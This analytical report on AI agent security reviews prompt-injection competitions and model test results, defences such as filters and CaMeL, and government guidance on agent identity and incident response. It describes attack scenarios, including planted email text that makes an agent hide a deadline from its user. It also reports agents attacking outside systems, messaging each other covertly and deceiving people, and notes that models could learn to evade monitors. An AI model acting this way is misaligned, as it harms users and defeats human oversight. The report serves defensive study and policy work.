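Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, later held a public competition with AISI and several developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. Planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the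 user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They beat all 13 models at least once, including Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist injection. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

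Dziemian and colleagues also reran successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on difficult science questions correlated only weakly with its resistance to attack, and the correlation could easily have been due to chance.

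These percentages don't measure the chance that a hostile email will hijack a company's agent. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers had also switched off developers' filters. But each attacker had to succeed in a single message and usually had to hide the result. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes.

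CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users understand the risks of different models. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model that month, but none of the 13 models was safe enough to run without other protection.

### Why a low rate is no guarantee

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent and describes it as a meaningful risk. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This chance is about 10% with 10 attempts and over 99% with 500.

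The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that one result does not affect the next, but real tests do not fully meet these assumptions. The table compares the calculation with CAISI's five tasks, figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and tests in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with that model in July 2026.

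| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Prediction if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 per task | Nearly 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 per scenario | 27 of 40 scenarios broken | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 per scenario | 9 of 14 scenarios broken | 1 of 14 |

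The calculation overstates the attacker's chance in every row, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13.

This is little comfort to a company whose agent does the vulnerable task. The average number of successful attacks is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, so if the successes are concentrated in fewer tasks, those tasks are more dangerous. An attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it.

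Attackers can also do better than calculated by learning from each failure, as the testers did when they raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Defenders can reduce attackers' chances by noticing failed attempts and blocking the sender. Attackers may not have to try the same target repeatedly, because a single planted web page can reach every agent that reads it.

### Results for models released in late 2026

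Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition to estimate the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts. The chance was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, released two months earlier, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

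GPT-5.6 Sol has two different scores because OpenAI and Anthropic ran different tests. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks, including some from a more recent competition. Its 8.5% for Astra therefore cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5.

Both companies used attacks developed against earlier models, as the US AI Safety Institute did when it first got 11% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores probably understate what an attacker could do after studying the new models. When Anthropic published its results, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders for successful attacks on Opus 5.

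An agent that resists attacks in one kind of work may not resist them in another. Without added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's Mythos 5 succeeded 0.45% of the time in coding but 29.7% in a web browser. Buyers often have less information than this. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026, it found no prompt injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models and only one score from OpenAI for GPT-5.5.

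### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate hostile text, then trains the model to resist it while still completing the user's task. In OpenAI's own tests, 96.23% of indirect attacks failed against GPT-5.6 Sol and 99.79% failed against Astra, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

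Filters work outside the model. Anthropic's "probes" check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In coding tests, they reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but on Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%. "Auto mode" adds a second filter that blocks actions that look dangerous before the agent takes them. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, while 3.70% of attempts succeeded without these safeguards.

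The Decoder reported that result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 129 scenarios are too few to support such a strong claim. Even if attackers could break 2% of comparable scenarios, they would break none in a test of this size about 7% of the time. Anthropic also ran the test itself, and its browser results do not include how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions.

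In 2024, AgentDojo tested a filter on an agent running GPT-4o. The filter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from about 58% to 8%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69% to about 41%. Newer filters may well make fewer mistakes, but a buyer needs both figures to judge a filter.

Filters also tend to do worse once attackers know about them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

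### Why injection may never disappear

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why he expected such failures to continue. He compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into something like a web form, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

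A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts what comes next from a single input that mixes instructions with other people's text. Training can make it more likely to follow the intended instructions, but nothing in the model enforces the distinction. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it could do, and to consider not using a language model where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

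The argument is strong evidence against any claim that a product stops prompt injection completely. It is weaker evidence about how often attacks will succeed, because a model without a guaranteed boundary could still make very few mistakes, and the latest results suggest that training is reducing them quickly. But an attacker can keep searching for the mistakes that remain. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

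### Limiting what an agent can do

David C prefers safeguards in ordinary software that restrict the agent's actions whatever it has read. He cites a rule from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more access than that person. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could not open the company's invoices. It also could not look up an invoice to answer a supplier's question, so the agent would be less useful to the company.

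AgentDojo tested a milder restriction in which the model chose the tools it needed from the user's request, before reading any outside data. This cut the attack success rate to about 7% without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. It does not help when the task and the attack need the same tool, as they did in 17% of the test cases and would in the supplier mailbox.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), deals with this by separating planning from reading. For the office worker's mailbox, it would work roughly like this:

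1. One model sees only the worker's request and writes a short program: read the supplier's message, find the question and draft a reply to the sender.
2. A second model reads the message and extracts the question. It has no tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each action, it checks the company's rules, such as one that invoices may go only to people already allowed to see them.

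If the message includes a request for the invoices, that request cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never receives it. The attacker could still supply a false delivery date or bank details. The company would need a rule, such as requiring a person to check any bank details that come from an email.

An agent completed 77% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. CaMeL also nearly tripled the amount of text the agent processed. Performance can fall much further when an agent has to choose each step from what it sees. A later version of CaMeL, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

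Telling an agent to ask for permission is a weaker restriction, because the model can fail to follow the instruction. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, first without and then with a written policy on when to ask the user. The policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Such a policy is clearly worth including, but a company that must prevent unauthorised payments needs its payment software to refuse any payment that lacks approval.

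### What guidance could recommend now

The tests give good support for limiting an agent's access and enforcing those limits outside the model. Every model in the competition failed at least once, and such limits work however an attacker words the planted text. They also give good support for testing each system with new attacks written for it, repeating the attempts, and reporting results for each kind of task as well as the average.

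Advice to add filters should be provisional. Filters often help, but the best results come from developers' tests of their own products, which usually don't report how much usefulness was lost. Designs like CaMeL offer stronger protection in principle, but researchers have measured their drawbacks mostly in simulated tasks. Advice to switch on a model's extended reasoning would be premature. Anthropic reports that extended reasoning reduced the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

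Some recommendations would be out of date before NIST could publish them, including the names of the most resistant models, lists of suspicious phrases, and pass marks on a particular benchmark. Anthropic has stopped reporting one injection benchmark and OpenAI has dropped two, because their recent models scored too well for the results to be informative. NIST took a year to finalise its last incident response draft, while Anthropic's attack success rate for 15 attempts fell by more than half in two months. Current scores would fit better on a web page, with the date and set of attacks beside each one.

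## The guidance issued for AI agents so far

By early December 2026, governments had issued about a dozen documents on the security of AI agents. Most recommend limiting what an agent can reach and enforcing the limit outside the model, which the tests support. The most detailed document is for the few organisations that train and test advanced agents. Companies that only use agents have more documents, but these mostly state principles. NIST had not yet published a draft of the controls that would let an assessor check whether a company follows the principles.

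### NIST's questions and plans

NIST began by asking the public for information on 8 January 2026, with comments due by 9 March. The request covered agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, and excluded ordinary chatbots and attackers' use of agents. NIST asked about problems that older guidance rarely covers, such as how to undo a series of unwanted actions, how to update an agent safely, and how to manage the risks when an agent deals with other agents or with people who aren't its users. It also listed six existing NIST publications, none written specifically for agents.

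On 17 February CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. The centre planned to support industry-written standards, encourage open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and research agent security and identity. The initiative is a work programme for standards bodies and developers, and contains no guidance on how companies should secure their systems.

### Giving each agent its own identity

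Many agents log in with an employee's account. If such an agent forwards the company's invoices, the log lists the employee as the sender, and an investigator may be unable to tell who or what was responsible. NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on this problem. NIST asked how companies should identify agents, how agents differ from other automated software, and which existing standards would need to change.

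About 650 people and organisations replied by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts a project like this. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to write new ones. In August NIST argued that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them.

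On 27 October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) turned these ideas into ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have an identity separate from that of the person it works for, and an investigator should be able to trace it back to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should get involved when the stakes rise. Fixed rules outside the model should decide what the agent may do, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions.

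The tenets address the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program into using authority that they lack themselves. Suppose the office worker's agent reads a supplier's message containing a planted request for last month's invoices. If the agent uses the worker's login, the file server will release the invoices because the worker is entitled to them. Under the tenets, the agent would have its own short-lived credential, which covers the supplier mailbox but not the invoices. The server would refuse the request whatever the model had read, and the log would show which agent made the request and for whom. But the credential would not stop the agent from misusing the email access it does need.

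NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every tenet. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, raises the case of one agent starting a second, which then calls a third. NIST's concept paper left open how authority should pass down such a chain. Galluzzo also warned of "consent exhaustion", where people approve requests without thinking because an agent asks too often.

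The tenets appear in a blog post for people who design enterprise and consumer identity systems. NIST plans to provide configuration details in an SP 1800 practice guide based on laboratory demonstrations. In September it outlined one demonstration in a software development environment, according to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*.

### The profile and the missing overlays

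NIST's Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft of December 2025 is for any organisation. It covers agents together with all other AI, and its advice describes outcomes but not how to achieve them.

The control overlays would be more useful to an administrator or assessor. NIST proposes five, two of them for agents. Federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53, so an agent overlay would fit directly into their existing work.

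NIST has made slow progress on the agent overlays. It released the concept paper on 14 August 2025, and in January 2026 it published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications and does not act on them. On 2 December 2026, 475 days after the concept paper, the project page still listed no draft of either agent overlay. The page's most recent update, in October, announced the project's new name. If NIST had released an agent draft that day and taken as long to finalize it as it took to finalize its last incident response guide, the final text would have come out in December 2027.

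### Advice for companies that use agents

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which is final, voluntary guidance for organisations that adopt AI agents. CISA (2026), one of the six, lists the main risks as agents gaining too much access, unexpected behaviour and unclear accountability. The agencies recommend against giving agents broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend several layers of defence, strong identity management, human oversight, continuous monitoring and regular security assessments.

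This advice is sound, and the tests support its central recommendation. But a company still has to decide what counts as broad access for an agent that answers suppliers, and two companies could decide differently while both believing they had followed the guidance.

Singapore's guidance is more detailed. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026, which is also voluntary and for organisations that use agents. It recommends that companies give an agent only the tools and data it needs, link its identity to a responsible person or department, and decide in advance which actions require approval. Companies should also run risky tasks, such as executing code, in a contained environment, and plan how to take a malfunctioning agent offline. In October 2025, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency had released for comment a draft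 addendum on securing agents, which recommends that companies map an agent's workflow and choose safeguards for the risks at each step.

The European standard EN 304 223, which ETSI published in January 2026, is the most suitable of these documents for formal checking. Like ETSI's standard for connected devices, it developed from a British code of practice. It sets requirements under 13 principles for developers and operators of AI systems. For example, they must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what it needs to function. That requirement suits an email agent well, but ETSI wrote the standard for AI systems in general, so a company could meet the standard without considering what happens when several agents exchange messages.

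### The October practices, stage by stage

The agencies moved faster after the incidents of summer 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) came out on 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium commented on the text, but the agencies do not appear to have released a public draft. The document is far more detailed about incidents than the six-agency guidance from May. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overlooks that earlier guidance when it calls the October document the first government effort of its kind for designers and deployers of agents.

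The ten practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA specifically mentioned unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

To prepare for incidents, an organisation should apply least privilege, tell agents clearly what they may and may not do, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible. It should use each machine only once if it can, and restrict agents to the intended communication channels. It should also look for places where an agent could leave code or messages, copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or run a model unobserved. Engineers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes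 in the set-up. Senior leaders should let a training run or test begin only if they are satisfied with the risk.

This advice improves on the usual default-deny rule, under which an assessor might have approved OpenAI's package store. An assessor following the October practices would have had to ask what the store could reach, whether agents could leave messages in it, and what would happen if they took control of it.

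Detection starts with a written boundary for each agent. The organisation should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and keep the logs where agents cannot change them. It can also plant canaries, such as a fake password that triggers an alert when an agent uses it. The agencies want organisations to test their monitors by attacking them, and to assume that an agent's output may contain text designed to exploit the monitor. That risk is real when the monitor is itself a language model, which is common. METR's president told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their test agents because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

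When something goes wrong, the organisation should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. It should revoke the credentials the agents used and preserve the evidence, including model weights, logs and actions that the system refused. People should verify the key facts. If investigators also use a model for this, it should come from a different family than the agent's model, presumably because models from the same family might make the same mistakes.

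Recovery means rebuilding from clean copies and then checking that the monitors, shutdown mechanisms and network limits work. Investigators can replay the agent's recorded actions to see whether the new controls would have caught them.

The agencies also point out that correcting a model after an incident could teach it to evade detection, a problem that ordinary incident response does not have. Suppose a monitor catches an agent attacking its package store during training, and the developer responds by penalising the model whenever the monitor raises an alert. The model could learn to leave the store alone, but it could also learn to attack the store in ways the monitor misses, since both avoid the penalty. The agencies therefore advise developers to recover in a way that neither reinforces the bad behaviour nor makes it harder to detect, though researchers do not yet have a dependable method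 for doing this.

The last three practices concern reporting. Organisations should notify everyone whose systems their agents compromised, including intermediaries that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' investigators. They should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near-misses. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible.

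Companies that follow this guidance may have to reconcile keeping so much evidence with privacy rules and their own schedules for deleting data, according to the National Law Review article. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors, but Johnson reports that critics already say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on METR and Redwood Research. More demand for audits would increase that dependence unless other firms learn to do the work.

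### Which events count as control incidents

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These limits count only if the operator imposed them to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. One event can be both kinds of incident.

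Suppose the mailbox agent sends invoices to a stranger, following an instruction in a supplier's message. The agencies would not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. If the agent sends the invoices to the same stranger because it wrongly guesses that he is the supplier's accountant, the event probably does count as a control incident, even though the company loses the same information in both cases.

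The distinction is reasonable for working out how to prevent a repeat, because the remedies differ. It does not help in the first hour, when the company knows only that the invoices have gone. Staff have to stop the agent, revoke its access and save the logs before they can find out why it acted.

A mixed case is harder to classify. The planted message might ask only for the invoices, but the agent might then find an administrator's password in an old email and use it to open the archive. The agencies treat actions "resulting from" a prompt injection as instructed. Read literally, that includes using the password, even though the attacker never mentioned one. The company would then attribute the agent's decision to the attacker, although the definition is supposed to identify this kind of behaviour.

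Anthropic's cases differ because the company had instructed its models to attack something and had not limited where they could look. They still fit the definition, because a limit can be implicit and an attack on an uninvolved company clearly exceeds the task. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of what can count. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes one case in which the model broke into an application, concluded that it was real and stopped. This case also counts because the model had already broken in, though stopping could make the incident less severe.

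Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so none escaped from a sandbox. AISI could not establish when the agent that deceived real people understood that they were real. Neither fact matters under the agencies' definition, which requires no escape and does not depend on what a model believed. Leaving out belief is one of the definition's strengths, because investigators can establish what an agent did much more reliably than what it understood.

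The word "implicit" gives operators some discretion. A company that wrote down few limits has to decide after the event which unwritten limits it had meant, and it may prefer an answer that leaves it with nothing to report. "Significant" has the same weakness. When OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another in May, the company could have called that a control incident, a near-miss or a curiosity. The agencies recommend scoring the severity of incidents but list the scoring method as an area for future work.

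The definition also affects what the government will learn, because the voluntary reports to CAISSI and the NSA cover control incidents and near-misses. Counts based on them would largely leave out prompt injection, the most thoroughly tested weakness of agents. In its January request, NIST had treated hostile input and misbehaviour by an uncompromised model as parts of the same security problem.

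### The organisations that agents reach

In December, the Mitiga executive who had counted more than 80 incidents argued in TechRadar that the agencies had written their guidance for the laboratories and neglected everyone else. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The executive also objected that the monitoring practice covers the model, its software, the host and the network, but not the identities and access tokens an agent uses to act in a customer's systems. A laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls, so the affected company has to find and revoke the rest.

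Mitiga sells security services to such companies, but the criticism is largely fair. The October document does say that a laboratory should notify affected parties, share timelines and transcripts, and have a channel through which outsiders can report that its agents have reached them. That channel would have given the administrator of the German wiki somewhere to complain, but the agencies do not explain what the administrator should do next. Reporting is also voluntary unless another law applies, so a laboratory that waits 84 days, as OpenAI did with Australia, may break no rule. According to The Vanguard USA, a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

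NIST, NSA and CISA write only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that use agents. Some clearly do, since the office worker's company could limit the agent's access, state its task, restrict its connections, log what it does and prepare a way to switch it off. But a company that rents its model over the internet cannot preserve the weights and may not be able to see the model's full reasoning. Only the developer can make recovery safe for training. The company would have to pick out the relevant practices itself, and a small one may not know which it can safely ignore.

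NIST had already dealt with part of the criticism elsewhere. The executive's first recommendation, to give each agent its own limited, short-lived and revocable credential, closely resembles the tenets NIST published 37 days earlier. Other recommendations, such as keeping access logs for longer than the typical 90 days and writing notification terms into contracts with agent suppliers, have no obvious equivalent in the October practices. The gap may persist, since ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that future phases may again address training and evaluation.

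### The workshop report and later warnings

The next NIST document, IR 8621, came out on 2 November. It is a final report, but it records what participants said at a workshop on 14 May and is not guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports attendance of more than 400. NIST took 172 days after the workshop to publish the report, almost twice as long as the agencies took to produce the October practices after OpenAI's announcement.

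The participants explained why ordinary incident response may not work for agents. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure because the same input can lead to different actions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that conventional monitoring can miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Participants wanted responders to be able to cut off an agent's permissions across all its services, and they wanted contracts to state when a supplier must report an incident.

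NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its incident response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Prompt injection would presumably go into Part A, which makes it easier to defend not counting it as a control incident. But a company whose agent has just emailed a stranger might have to consult both parts to learn which applies. NIST is also considering changes to its guidance on logs and plans a standing group where organisations can exchange lessons.

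On 30 November, CISA issued an alert warning that attackers are using agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA found that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but that attackers still exploit the same weaknesses. CISA recommended exposing fewer systems to the internet, fixing dangerous flaws first, and keeping logs on a separate, protected platform. A company needs the same defences against a laboratory's stray agent, so the alert provides some of the advice for outsiders that the October practices lack.

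### What each document covers

The table leaves out the documents that contain only questions or announced plans, along with Singapore's draft addendum and the November alert. A dash means a subject is not among a document's main recommendations, though the full text may mention it.

| Document | For whom | Identity | Permissions | Isolation | Monitoring | Shutdown | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
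| Ten design tenets (blog post, October 2026) | Designers of identity systems for companies and consumers | Main subject | Minimal and temporary | – | Record the agent cannot alter | Revocable access | – |
| Cyber AI Profile (preliminary draft, December 2025) | Any organisation that uses AI | General outcome | General outcome | General outcome | General outcome | General outcome | General outcome |
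| Agent control overlays (planned) | Federal agencies and others that use SP 800-53 | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft | No draft |
| *Careful Adoption* (final, May 2026) | Organisations that adopt agents | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| October practices (version 1.0, 2026) | Laboratories and evaluators; possibly deployers | Revoking credentials | Yes | In detail | In detail | In detail | In detail |
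| IR 8621 (final workshop report, November 2026) | People who manage AI incidents | Participants' views | Participants' views | Participants' views | Participants' views | Participants' views | Participants' views |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (standard, January 2026) | Developers and operators of AI systems | – | Yes | Development environments | Yes | – | Help for affected users |
| Singapore's framework (final, January 2026) | Organisations that use agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

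## What guidance for AI agents would need to cover

A company that wants to secure an email agent can already find sound principles, but few rules that an assessor could check. Model developers, security companies, banks, trade associations and research institutes have told NIST what they think should fill that gap. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive comments on NIST's January request for information.

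### What the commenters told NIST

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's summary of the comments, reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries discourage companies from using them. Commenters also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Many wanted NIST to add material on agents to its existing documents instead of starting a new framework. BSA (2026), a software trade group, wanted to modernise traditional defences without replacing them.

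Commenters with different interests also agreed that companies should not rely on the model to protect itself. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, its tools, the "harness" (software that passes information between the model and the tools) and the environment where they run. It argues that most testing concentrates on the model, although the harness and environment determine how much damage a failure can do. The OpenID Foundation, a standards group for online identity, similarly argues in its *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) that even a model that resisted every prompt injection could cause harm if it had too much access. Anthropic's view is more credible because the company sells models and might prefer to promise that they are safe, though its view also puts more of the responsibility on customers, who often control the environment.

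The OpenID Foundation and Anthropic disagree about how specific guidance should be. The OpenID Foundation wants NIST to set maximum lifetimes for tokens, the temporary credentials that software uses to show what it is allowed to do. Its members had found agents using tokens that stayed valid for four months, and it thinks most tokens should expire within minutes. Anthropic warns that any specific technical requirement could be too narrow to be widely useful or too broad to be effective. A ten-minute limit would suit an agent that answers one email, but an agent that runs software tests overnight would need a way to renew its token. NIST could therefore require tokens to expire when the task ends and set a different maximum for each type of agent.

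The OpenID Foundation and Anthropic also have different concerns about identity. The foundation wants agents and tools to come with signed information that other systems can check automatically, and suggests OpenID Federation as one way to do this. Anthropic supports identifying agents to websites, but fears that companies operating between agents and websites could use the information to block agents or charge them for access. Both have something to gain, since the foundation maintains the standard it suggests and Anthropic sells agents that need to reach websites. NIST could specify what an identity has to prove without requiring a particular technology.

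### Authority, identity and tools

Anthropic gives the example of a user who tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only that person's emails from the last month, but the agent deletes both groups. Nobody attacked the agent, and it had permission to delete emails. Guidance therefore has to require a written **task scope** that states what the agent may change, what it must leave alone, and how many actions it may take before it stops. An assessor can compare the scope with the agent's permissions and give the agent ambiguous requests to see whether it asks for clarification. The limit on actions is especially useful because an agent that can delete only 20 emails cannot empty a large inbox, even if it misreads the request.

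Rules on **identity and delegation** should stop agents from using employees' logins. The OpenID Foundation's members report that insurance companies have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. NIST's October tenets would already give each agent its own identity, traceable to a person. Guidance should add that an agent handing part of a task to another agent may pass on only the access that part requires. To test these rules, an assessor can trace each of ten logged actions to an agent and a person, then use the second agent's credential to try something outside its part of the task.

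Permissions are harder to set for an agent that several people share. The OpenID Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a chat channel with 12 members. The safest default is to let the agent read only what all 12 may read, because otherwise one member could use it to see another's files. This makes the agent less useful, so a company might prefer to give it a separate collection of documents that the whole channel may see.

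Guidance on **tool permissions** should tell companies to specify the permitted actions, records, recipients and amounts for each tool, as well as which tools an agent may use. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, doesn't need to be able to pay anyone else. The assessor should then send a forbidden request directly to the tool, without going through the model. If the assessor only asks the agent to break the rule and the model declines, the test doesn't show whether the tool would have blocked the request.

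### Isolation, untrusted input and other agents

To keep **test and live environments** apart, a company has to identify its live systems, make sure that test credentials do not work on them, and name the person who checks. The assessor can test the separation by trying to reach the internet and a live database from a test machine. Guidance also has to specify how strong the isolation should be. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, recommended virtual machines over containers. Containers share the host's operating system, so a flaw in that system could let an agent escape. A container may be enough for an agent that only summarises public documents, but an agent that runs code from strangers needs stronger protection.

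**Untrusted input** should include anything an outsider could have written or influenced, even if the agent has saved it in its own notes. Anthropic points out that an agent can store a false statement during one task and act on it much later, when filters are no longer checking the original source. A company should specify what its agent may not do with such material unless ordinary software or a person checks it first.

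*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a submission from the policy institute CNAS, gives an example of such a check. Even if an agent follows a fixed plan, as with CaMeL, hidden text in an email can make it send its reply to an attacker's address. Software that accepts only addresses from an approved contact list would block the message. It could not detect a misleading summary, so Hayum and colleagues recommend that a person review such text.

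An assessor can test those checks directly and try planted instructions repeatedly. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the assessor can be 95% confident that the success rate for such attacks is below 1%. With 30 attempts, the assessor can only be that confident that the rate is below about 10%. Neither result applies to attacks the assessor did not try, so a good score should not excuse a company from the other checks.

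For **communication between agents**, the company needs a list of which agents may exchange messages and where, and it should treat messages from other agents as untrusted. Anthropic warns that a main agent is likely to trust a helper's report more than a web page, even if the helper is repeating what an attacker wrote on that page. Hayum and colleagues cite a simulation of a million agents in which one compromised agent corrupted all the others within 27 to 31 rounds of paired conversations. Real agents are less uniform, so this is only an indication of how quickly an attack could spread. An assessor can plant a harmless, recognisable phrase in one agent's input and look for it in the other agents' messages and files. Anthropic thinks it is too early to prescribe designs for groups of agents, but this test works with any design.

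**Third-party tools** can change after a company approves them. The OpenID Foundation describes a tool that supposedly supplies a random daily fact but later starts stealing data. Guidance should require a named approver for each tool, a fixed version where possible, and a new review if the tool's description changes. The assessor can change the description of a test tool and see whether the agent still uses it. This check will not catch a remote tool whose operator changes its behaviour but not its description, so the company also has to limit the data the tool receives.

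### Monitoring, approval and shutdown

The OpenID Foundation lists what logs should record whenever an agent receives access. They should include who granted the access, which agent received it, whom the agent was working for, what the access covered, how long it lasted, any reduction in access when the agent passed it on, and whether the final system allowed the action. The agent must not be able to alter these records. An assessor can test the logs by trying to delete an entry with the agent's credential, then asking someone who did not see the run to reconstruct it from the logs. The assessor should also send forbidden traffic over every type of connection the agent can use, because the OpenID Foundation found that some streaming connections bypass the filters that inspect ordinary web traffic.

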